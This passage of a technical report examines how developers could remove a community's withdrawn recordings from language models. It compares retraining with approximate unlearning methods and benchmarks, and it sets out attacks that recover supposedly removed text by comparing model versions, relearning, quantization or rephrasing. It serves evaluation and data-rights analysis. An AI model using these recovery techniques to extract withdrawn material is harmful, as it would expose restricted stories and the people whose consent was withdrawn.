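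The method worked on models with 160 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion weights. Each replay matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit, in both the weights and the optimiser's running averages. The two runs shared most of their code, so this check could miss an error common to both. Ordinary retraining on the same remaining data, with the gaps left by the deleted items closed up, gave different weights. Both sets of weights are legitimate results of training without the deleted items, so a developer that promises exact removal should say which one it means.

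Replay saved almost no time when the deleted items were scattered. For the largest model, with a random 5% of the data withdrawn, it took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The log itself is tiny, at 4 megabytes beside an 11-gigabyte checkpoint, but the developer has to repeat every step from the first deleted item onwards. If *m* items fall at random in a run, the average share to repeat is about

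$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

On average, the replay covers half the run for one withdrawn item, 95% for 20, and 99.9% for the 1,200 transcript sequences. It covers less if the items appeared late in training. When Abdullah X withdrew 203 items from the later part of the smallest model's run, the replay covered 41% of the steps.

All of these runs took less than an hour on a single GPU and continued training models that others had already pretrained. Pretraining a 70-billion-weight model takes thousands of GPUs, and the order in which they combine their results can change the last digits of a sum, enough to prevent an exact match. Abdullah X has not shown that replay works on more than one GPU. Developers also cannot use replay on a model if they did not log its training.

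Someone testing such a model from outside might not notice the removal. The 1.5-billion-weight model had trained on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. After a replay without 400 of them, it scored almost the same on those 400 as before. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from this because nobody had measured how much the original model learned from the questions.

### Saving the recordings for last

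Choosing when the model sees the data can save far more computation than keeping a log. If the developer had held the transcripts back until the last 200 billion of its 15 trillion tokens, it could remove them by repeating only that stretch without them, which would take about 58,000 GPU-hours. It would not need to replay the remaining data in the original order, because a model retrained without the transcripts from a clean checkpoint, one saved before they were used, keeps no trace of them. If the recordings appear only in fine-tuning, the pretrained model is the clean checkpoint, and the developer has to redo only the fine-tuning.

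However, if a developer put every source with uncertain consent into the last stage of training, that stage would be long, and each withdrawal would mean repeating much of it. Late data can also affect a model more than early data, so the community should ask whether it wants that before it agrees to the arrangement. The checkpoint saved before that stage is free of the transcripts only if nobody had already put a copy on the web where a crawler could find it.

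### Comparing the old model with the new one

Exact removal can also help someone recover the removed text, if they still have the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, on several datasets. They then went back to the pretrained versions and fine-tuned them again without a tenth of the data. An attacker who knows the first half of a removed passage asks both versions for the probability of each possible next token and scores the token by

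$$\log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}})$$

where $w$ is greater than 1, so that the score exaggerates whatever changed between the versions. Suppose the old model gives the name "Mary" a probability of 30% and the new one 10%, while "she" has 40% and 45%. With $w = 2$, "Mary" scores 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 (before taking the logarithm) and "she" about 0.36. The old model alone would have chosen "she". The attacker also ignores any token that the old model considers very unlikely, which keeps the text coherent.

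| Share of removed passages completed word for word (news and books benchmark MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model alone | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models compared | 22.4% | 43.8% |

An attacker could learn almost nothing from the new models alone, so the retraining worked as intended. For Llama 2, most of the risk came from the old model, and comparing the old and new models added about five percentage points to the attacker's success rate. For Phi-1.5, the comparison more than doubled the attacker's success rate.

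The transcripts are probably much safer than these passages. Wu and colleagues removed a tenth of a small fine-tuning dataset, whereas the transcripts are one part in three million of a pretraining corpus. Two separate pretraining runs also differ in many random ways, which would help to hide such a small change. Replaying a logged run removes that randomness, so every difference between the models would come from the deletion. Comparing them might therefore reveal more about the deleted text, though none of these experiments tested this.

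If a song is secret, the community should find out who has the old model before asking for a new one. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retire the old version and stop showing users its token probabilities, but someone may already have saved the old probabilities for passages that interested them. With an open-weight model, anyone can keep the old copy and compare it with the new one.

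### Retraining on a schedule

A developer that cannot afford to retrain for every request can collect requests and retrain at fixed intervals, an option that Bogen and colleagues mention in a footnote. If 1,000 people withdraw in a year, one run at the end of the year uses about 4,400 GPU-hours per request. But a request that arrives at a random time waits on average for half the interval and then for the run itself, which takes about a month and a half on 4,000 GPUs. A request that arrives just after the developer has finalised the list waits for the whole interval and the run.

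| Retraining | GPU-hours per year | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 17.5 million | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Every 6 months | 8.8 million | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Every year | 4.4 million | 7.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Every 2 years | 2.2 million | 13.5 months | 25.5 months |

Testing and fine-tuning would add some weeks to each wait. Where the GDPR's right to erasure covers a model's weights, it requires erasure "without undue delay", and a developer would struggle to defend a year's wait. A community that nobody asked for consent might find even three months too long.

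Removal adds almost no cost if the developer was going to train a new model anyway, because the only extra work is finding the 5 million tokens to leave out. But the new model must start from random weights or from a checkpoint that predates the recordings. Starting from the finished weights of an earlier model, as Apertus 1.5 did, would not be enough.

Batching deletions, such as removing one withdrawn song along with a thousand other works, does little to hide what the developer removed. When Wu and colleagues varied the share of data they removed, the number of passages they could extract changed little.

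If a community accepts a schedule, it should ask for a fixed date for retiring the old model. Otherwise, the developer could train a clean model on time and keep selling the old one. The community should also ask the developer to immediately stop putting the recordings to new uses, since that does not require retraining.

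## Editing a trained model so that it forgets

A developer that does not want to wait for the next training run can use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of an existing model to make it resemble the retrained reference model. For a model with 70 billion weights, ten passes over the 5 million tokens of transcripts, with the same amount of other text alongside, would take about 30 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $60, compared with nearly $9 million for retraining. But no approximate unlearning method guarantees how close the edited model gets to the reference, so the developer has to test it.

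### Running the training backwards

The earliest method for language models, gradient ascent, uses the ordinary training rule with the sign reversed:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the average loss on the forget set. Each step makes the words of the transcripts less likely. The method needs only the weights and the forget set. But it does not retrace the original training steps, because it computes gradients at the final weights, while training computed them at earlier weights.

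Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training pushes the next token's score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so the pushes fade as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes the score down by the same amount, so the push grows as the model forgets, from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 0.99 at 1%, and it stays near 1 however unlikely the token becomes.

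Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent soon makes a model produce gibberish on every subject, which they call catastrophic collapse. When they used it to make a model forget two of 200 invented authors, the model came closest to the reference model after six steps and then deteriorated quickly. The best stopping point varied from case to case without any clear pattern, so a developer without a reference model would have trouble finding it.

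The usual remedy is to add a retain term, which trains the model on text it should keep:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the retained text. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, draw one retained example for every forgotten one, so the amount of computation still depends only on the size of the forget set. They also try replacing $L_{\text{retain}}$ with a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving the model's predictions on retained text away from the original model's.

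That penalty works badly for the lent recordings because the original model learned from them, and the penalty uses that model's behaviour on everything else as the target. Suppose the retained text includes a neighbouring community's stories in the same language. A model retrained without the recordings would probably predict those stories less well than the original does. The penalty pushes the edited model to predict them as well as the original, so it preserves some of what the original learned from the recordings.

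Choosing the retained text is difficult. Maini and colleagues think text close in meaning to the forget set would probably work best, but they expect it to be hard to find outside a benchmark. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model without its training data must find substitute text or, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey, omit the loss term that uses retained text.

### A loss with a floor

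Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. They started from preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to a passage, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ controls how soon the method eases off. As the passage becomes very unlikely, the fraction approaches zero and the loss approaches log 1, which is zero. It cannot go lower, whereas the quantity that gradient ascent minimises can fall forever.

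The effect on the weights is the same as that of gradient ascent, except that NPO multiplies each passage's gradient by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_{\text{new}}^{\beta}}{p_{\text{new}}^{\beta} + p_{\text{old}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models give the passage the same probability, so $W$ is 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and each of the passage's 20 tokens has become ten times less likely. The passage is then $10^{20}$ times less likely and $W$ is about 0.02, so the method barely lowers its probability further. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand steps to a million would multiply the distance by 1,000 under gradient ascent and by about two under NPO. The proof does not extend to language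 models.

NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that it removes the targeted data less strongly. NPO also needs the original model during the edit, to supply $p_{\text{old}}$.

With a retain term added, NPO was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that made the model forget 20 of the 200 authors, by the benchmark's statistical test, while keeping most of its other abilities. When asked about a forgotten author, the model answered fluently but got the facts wrong. This is close to what a retrained model would do when asked about an invented author. If the forgotten material were a clan's history, though, such answers might be worse than a refusal, because the model would be making up stories about real families.

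### Scrambling the representation

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) intervenes partway through the model. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its representation, which later layers work from. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

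where $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the representations in the edited and original models, $u$ is a direction drawn at random before the edit begins, and $c$ sets how far along it to go. In this formula $\beta$ is the weight of the retain term. The first term moves every passage in the forget set towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little to work with. The second keeps other text where it was.

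According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), RMU requires forget data, retain data and a frozen copy of the original model. It also takes some tuning, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separately adjusts the target layer, the layers whose weights may change, and $c$. A variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) scales the target to the size of each passage's original representation, so one value of $c$ does not have to suit every passage.

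Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it redirects the model's representations without trying to reverse what training did. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but add that many such attempts may only suppress in practice. RMU also poses a further risk with the transcripts, because the most obvious thing they share is their language. The edit could therefore scramble the model's representations of every text in that language, including the neighbours' texts.

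### Subtracting a difference between checkpoints

Another approach does arithmetic on the weights. In the older version, the developer trains the finished model further on the forget set and records how each weight moves. Starting again from the finished model, the developer then moves each weight the same distance in the opposite direction. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that this left a model reciting news articles almost as well as before.

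Rezaei and colleagues suspect that a finished model shows the effect of the data poorly because it has already absorbed that data. Their method, model state arithmetic, starts instead from a checkpoint $\theta_0$ saved before the model met the forget set. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the checkpoint on the forget set, which gives weights $\theta_1$.
2. Take the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_0$, the forget vector.
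3. Subtract a multiple of it from the finished model $\theta_{\text{final}}$.

$$\theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \gamma(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

The optional last term adds back a vector that the developer obtains in the same way from a sample of the retain set. Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the checkpoint, 0.43 after fine-tuning on the transcripts, and 0.70 in the finished model. With $\alpha = 1$ and no retain vector, the edit subtracts the 0.03 change from fine-tuning and sets the weight to 0.67. The 0.03 is only an estimate of the transcripts' effect on the finished model's weight, because it ignores how they changed what the model learned from later text.

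Checkpoints closer to the forget set work better, but Rezaei and colleagues report that checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier can still be effective. If a developer scattered the transcripts at random through pretraining, however, the last checkpoint saved before the model saw any of them will probably come from the first thousandth of the run.

### Training a fresh network on the edited model's outputs

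Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) edit a model by one of the methods above and then distil it into a student that starts from random weights. Because the student is trained on the teacher's outputs and receives none of its weights, knowledge that the edit has merely hidden tends not to transfer.

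In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They edited it to forget the Korean, then distilled it into student models. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only been edited, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

A fresh student costs about as much as a new model, so they also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it:

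$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise like that used to initialise a new network, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of damage. Distillation then restores the student to within 5% of the teacher's performance on retained data. More damage removes more of what the model should forget but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, using 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining. If that ratio holds for a model with 70 billion weights, the method would take 2.6 to 3.5 million GPU-hours instead of 4.4 million.

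The ratio comes from very small models. With Gemma 2, which has 2 billion weights, Lee, Foote and colleagues were able to distil on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting the targeted material and keeping the rest.

The method's main advantage may be that it requires less searching. Retraining requires the developer to find every copy of the withdrawn data, whereas this method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The rest, including the Korean text, went to the student unsorted. In the invented case, the new model would also process the transcripts and learn the edited model's responses to them, unless the developer filtered the transcripts out first.

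### Keeping the recordings in order to remove them

| Method | Withdrawn data | Retained data | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All of it | None | Nothing |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | All of it | A sample | The original model, for the KL version |
| NPO | All of it | Usually a sample | The original model |
| RMU | Examples | A sample | The original model |
| Checkpoint subtraction | All of it | Optional | A checkpoint from before the data |
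| Distillation after an edit | Examples | A large share of the training data | Most of the computation of a new run |

Every editing method described here needs the withdrawn data as input, because the developer has to run the model on the transcripts again to edit them out. A community that has just told the developer to stop using its recordings would therefore have to permit one more use. Retraining does not require this further use, because the developer only has to recognise the transcripts, for instance by their fingerprints, to leave them out.

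If the developer promptly deletes every copy, as the second demand requires, it can no longer edit its models to forget the data. Editing first gives it a reason to keep the files for as long as it has models left to edit or test. Some by-products of editing are also sensitive. A forget vector records roughly what the transcripts do to a model's weights, so someone could reproduce that effect by adding the vector to a clean checkpoint.

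The best arrangement is probably for the developer to delete its copies and the community to lend the transcripts back for the edit, with a list of the models concerned and a date for the final deletion. The model also trained on reposts and translations, which may not match the community's copy, so somebody would have to collect those as well. The community might reasonably refuse to lend the transcripts, which would leave retraining as the only kind of removal.

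### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers compare these methods mainly on two benchmarks. One is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, for which Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because GPT-4 otherwise gave most of the authors similar lives. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

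TOFU has two scores. Model utility combines results on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts, in such a way that one very bad result pulls the whole score down. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the size of the last two sets as 100 and 117 questions. Forget quality compares the edited model with one fine-tuned only on the authors it should keep. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio is

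$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the right answer, reworded}}$$

with both probabilities adjusted for length. If the author wrote historical fiction, for example, one wrong answer might be romance. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then checks whether the two models' ratios follow the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 means that it found no significant difference, and researchers usually count this as successful forgetting.

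This standard is lenient for small forget sets. With 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions can differ by up to 30 percentage points at some value of $R$ before the difference counts as significant; with 400, the limit is about 10. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that produces gibberish can score well, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Even so, none of the four simple methods they tried passed on the smallest forget set.

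MUSE uses real text. One part consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, and the other takes the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. It has six criteria. The first three are for the data's owner and the rest for the developer:

- the model does not recite the text
- it cannot answer questions about the content
- nobody can tell that it trained on the text
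- it keeps its other knowledge
- the method copes with large forget sets
- the method copes with one request after another.

For the third, Lee, Huang and colleagues use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. An edit fails the test if the model still assigns a passage an unusually high probability, because the passage was then probably in the training data. It also fails if the probability is extremely low, because someone has then probably tried to remove the passage. The ideal leakage score is zero, with a negative score indicating too little forgetting and a positive score too much.

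| MUSE news, 2024 | Recites text | Knows content | Leakage | Keeps other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO, retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
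| Subtraction from the final model | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

A good method would match the second row, and none comes close. Used alone, NPO made the model collapse here as completely as gradient ascent did, so its bounded loss slows a collapse but does not always prevent one. With a retain term, NPO stopped the model from reproducing the articles but left most of the facts in the model. The damage grew with the size of the forget set and with each further request. The largest forget set that Lee, Huang and colleagues tried had 3.3 million tokens, fewer than the transcripts contain.

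### Where the methods stand in 2026

TOFU is still the usual starting point. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed, and *ICCU* (2026) uses it in its original form. *R-TOFU* (2025) extends it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models may reveal a forgotten fact in either the reasoning or the answer.

The benchmark's scoring has changed more than its questions. Rezaei and colleagues object that measures of word overlap penalise a model for answering in the expected form even when the fact is wrong. They have GPT-4o judge whether an answer is closest to the truth, the reference model's answer or a wrong answer. They report that, by measures like these, checkpoint subtraction matches the reference model more closely than existing methods do and leaks less on the Harry Potter half of MUSE.

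*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven methods on both benchmarks, but did not include checkpoint subtraction or distillation after an edit. It used four criteria: forgetting, keeping other knowledge, hiding the deletion from outsiders, and giving the developer a statistic to demonstrate the deletion. No method met all four. Four methods met three: NPO, PDU and UNDIAL (which both reshape the output probabilities), and DPO (preference training towards answers like "I don't know"). Gradient ascent did not fully meet any of the criteria.

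The table shows scores for five of the methods, tested on a model with 8 billion weights for TOFU and one with 7 billion for MUSE. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | TOFU, 20 authors: forgets | Keeps | Hides the deletion | MUSE books: forgets | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
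| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

RMU was nearly perfect at forgetting authors without other losses, but on the novels it wiped out everything the model should have kept. Gradient ascent's results changed almost as abruptly within TOFU. With ten authors to forget, it scored 0.02 for forgetting and 0.99 for keeping, so it had done almost nothing, but with 20 it destroyed most of the knowledge the model should have kept. A good score on one forget set is therefore weak evidence about the next, so a developer would have to tune and test its method again for the transcripts.

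Tiwary and colleagues also propose a remedy, which raises the average TOFU scores in this setting to at least 0.93 on every criterion. The original model drafts each answer, and the edited model is used only to check it. If the edited model assigns a draft a much lower probability than the original does, the system rejects the draft and generates another. The remedy works less well on MUSE, where it cuts retained knowledge of the news articles from 0.57 to 0.38. More importantly, every answer still comes from the model that trained on the withdrawn data, so the system with the best results on the standard benchmark suppresses the data without removing it. The lending community would be right to reject the remedy as an answer to its third demand.

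### What the benchmarks leave out

Both benchmarks add the forget set by fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation by design, since it lets them control what the model has seen and produce a reference model with little compute. But the methods then only have to undo the last thing the model learned, from a few thousand items that it saw several times. The transcripts would be spread among 15 trillion tokens, and many would appear before most of the training had taken place. Good scores on TOFU are therefore little evidence that an edit can remove what a model learned from the transcripts.

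Both benchmarks are in English, which a model learns from trillions of other tokens. Forgetting 20 authors should not affect its English, so the benchmarks can treat any loss outside the forget set as damage. But if the transcripts are most of the model's training data in the community's language, a faithful edit would have to reduce its fluency in that language as much as retraining without them does. Neither benchmark tests this. The Korean experiment comes closer, but Korean made up half of that model's training data and the aim was to remove all of it.

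Invented authors are also unusually easy to separate from everything else, because they have no ties to the retained authors and no other text mentions them. Tiwary and colleagues attribute the loss of retained knowledge on MUSE partly to names, phrases and themes that appear in both the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained. A community's recordings would share all of these with its neighbours' recordings, along with most of the vocabulary.

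Neither benchmark includes sound, so a model could pass both and still reproduce a dead grandmother's voice. Both also come with questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text. Community members are best able to write such questions for the transcripts, but questions about the community's restricted stories would point the developer to those stories, just as a detailed withdrawal request would.

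## What tests of edited models have found

TOFU and MUSE score an edited model once, straight after the edit, with questions in a fixed wording. Users also fine-tune models, compress them to fit cheaper hardware, and ask questions in ways no tester planned for. Since 2024, researchers have done all this to edited models and recovered much of the material the edits were meant to remove.

### Relearning

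In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an edited model on a little related text and check whether the removed content returns. The test is most convincing when the text omits that content. A model that never learned a book's title cannot learn it from a passage that doesn't mention it, so if the title reappears, the weights must still have held it.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether further training could restore unlearned information in Phi-1.5, a small language model. They first used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then chose one book by each author, set aside every question that mentioned it, and trained the edited model on some of the remaining questions. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Given a list of his books to complete, the original model produced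 *Le Petit Sultan* and the edited model produced "Tensor Law". After training on questions that mentioned only the other book, the edited model produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. When the edit was light, the missing titles came back more than 70% of the time. They came back less often after heavier edits, and longer retraining did not always recover more of them.

Researchers also recovered unlearned material from the Harry Potter novels. A version of Llama 2 that no longer named Hermione Granger did so again after training on excerpts that never mentioned her. In another test, general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4, were enough to make a model recite text from one of the novels. None of the text used in these tests was secret or hard to find. A school that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own lessons about the lending community could unintentionally bring back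 a restricted story.

Researchers disagree about which texts best reverse the edits when a model is trained on them. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep, found that every text it tried partly reversed the edits, and that closely related text worked best. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the related texts were also longer, so training on them took more steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and used the best result reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of Harry. Using the best of many results raises every text's score, even if the text has no real effect, so some of the filler's success may be noise.

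In their own, more telling experiment, they made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors and then asked it for the authors' full names. Training it on other questions about the same authors brought back few names, even though those questions contained them. Training it on questions that asked for different authors' full names brought back many more. The sentence pattern mattered more than the subject, which suggests that the edit had mainly taught the model to fail at one kind of sentence.

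Linguists often put the same questionnaire to speakers in many villages. If the lent recordings include such interviews, the text most likely to undo an edit could be a neighbouring community's answers to the same questions. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found a fairly simple defence in paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence patterns before the edit. This made relearning much less effective and reduced the edit's damage to the rest of the model. But the developer would have to produce dozens of new versions of stories it has just agreed to stop using.

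A retrained reference model can also learn quickly, so content that returns during relearning does not always prove that an edit failed. To account for this, *UNO* (2025) gave the same 50 training updates to retrained image generators and to ones edited to forget one category of picture. The edited models then produced less of the forgotten category than the retrained one when the pictures were handwritten digits, but every edited model recovered more of it when they were photographs of faces. Success on one dataset also failed to carry over to the other in the TOFU and MUSE scores.

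### Compression to fewer bits

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. To run a model on a laptop, people often round the weights to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values within each group of weights. They may do this without any interest in the removed data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed models that had unlearned the news articles or novels in the MUSE benchmark. They report that unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place on average, rising to 83% after compression to 4 bits. The table shows how much of the text some of the models reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 100.

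| Model | News, 16 bits | News, 4 bits | Novels, 16 bits | Novels, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO, retain term | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 16.6 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The 21% and the 83% appear to be measured against different baselines. Before compression, gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 13.0 on the novels, which is 13% of the original model's score. After compression it scored 75.6. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this as about 89%, which is its share of the compressed original's score, but it is only 76% of the uncompressed original's. The 83% therefore means that, once compressed, the edited models behaved almost like unedited models that had also been compressed.

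The best evidence in the table comes from the retrained reference model. Compression slightly lowered its scores, so compression does not by itself make a model recite text, and its effect on the edited models was only to undo the edits.

The reason is that editing methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding wipes out small changes. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the available values are 25 apart, and with 8 bits they are about 1.6 apart. If an edit moves a weight by an amount $\delta$ smaller than the gap $\Delta$, and the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, then

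$$\Pr(\text{the rounded value changes}) = \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

Changing a weight by 1 changes its rounded value in 4% of cases with 4 bits and 64% with 8. In the remaining cases, the edited weight rounds to the same value as the original. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the failure in the same way. This explanation also fits the finding that compression to 8 bits made little difference.

Several later methods pass this test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues themselves tried making larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. With this remedy, a model edited using NPO with a retain term recited nothing from the novels after compression, compared with a recitation score of 66.0 without the remedy. When combined with gradient ascent, however, the remedy reduced the model's scores for truthfulness and general factual knowledge to almost zero.

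More recent results are better. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression to 4 bits raised the score for knowledge of the news articles by 9 points, to 28.8, still below the retrained model's score. Neither recitation nor knowledge increased for the novels. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The 83% figure therefore fairly describes the standard methods of 2024, but not approximate unlearning in general.

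### Rephrased and translated questions

People without access to an edited model's weights can sometimes still recover removed information. Yoon, Hong and colleagues cite several studies that did this by rewording questions or translating them into other languages. Their own finding about sentence patterns suggests that this works because an edit that mainly affects one form of question leaves the same fact retrievable through other forms.

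The developer would edit the model using transcripts of the lent recordings in the community's language, but most users would ask about them in English. After the edit, the model might no longer continue a story in its original words but still summarise the plot for a tourist. Testing for this takes people who know both the stories and how outsiders ask about them, and a developer is unlikely to employ anyone with that knowledge.

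### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, before and after edits meant to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single removal request, the activations had almost the same structure as before, even where accuracy on the material to be removed had fallen.

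Their explanation is that a small change near the output can greatly alter a model's answers while leaving the earlier layers intact. This is plausible, but similar activations alone don't prove that the removed data remains in the model, because leaving a few hundred documents out of training would presumably also have little effect on how a model represents text.

The researchers also tried to reverse the edits, which provides stronger evidence. The table shows each model's accuracy on the forgotten and retained data. The original model scored 78.9% on the forgotten data and 65.5% on the retained data. For each of the first three edits, the researchers processed 100 removal requests in sequence, then trained the model again on the removed data. For the last, they processed 50 requests with a method that changes only the most influential weights, then trained the model on unrelated data.

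| Edit | Forgotten / retained after the edit | Forgotten / retained after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate steps | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% |
| NPO, moderate steps | 51.0% / 52.3% | 82.7% / 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, large steps | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% |
| Selected weights only | 27.8% / 51.4% | 31.5% / 53.5% |

The first model looked ruined but recovered completely after relearning. The third was ruined, and this was detectable before relearning because its activations had moved more than ten times as far from the original as the first model's. The last edit comes closest to what a developer would want, because the forgetting lasted and the damage was moderate. However, its test was easier than the others'. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, whereas this model was retrained on data unrelated to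 what it had lost.

These comparisons also do not separate how much the models remembered from how much they learned afresh, since retraining on the removed data teaches that data to any model. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, separate the two by including models that had never been trained on the data. They did not test an unlearning method, but their study is especially relevant to the lent recordings because it used speech recognisers. They trained models on one language, such as German, and then only on another, such as French.

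After 4,000 updates on French, a model trained first on German predicted German text from speech with 25.9% accuracy. Random audio gave 25.4%, so by this measure the model had lost its German. In French, it matched a model trained only on French. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, identified German speech sounds more accurately from the German-first model's early layers than from the French-only model's. When the researchers then trained both models on German, the German-first model needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach 70% accuracy. Replacing its early layers with those of the French-only model reduced this advantage.

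A saving of 14% is small, and nobody could reconstruct a recording from it. But it shows that a speech model can fail every ordinary test in a language and still carry traces of having learned it. The probe would be poor evidence that a model had learned from a particular set of tapes, because models that had started with English, a relative of German, also did better on German sounds than French-only models did. If a developer had trained on recordings from both the lending community and neighbours who share its language, the probe might find traces of that language but could not show whose recordings had left them.

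### Why the benchmarks missed these failures

One problem is that an edit can score well on the TOFU benchmark by adapting to its wording. TOFU's questions follow a few patterns, and its invented authors are easy to tell apart from everything else, so a method can train the model to recognise questions about the forgotten authors and answer them badly.

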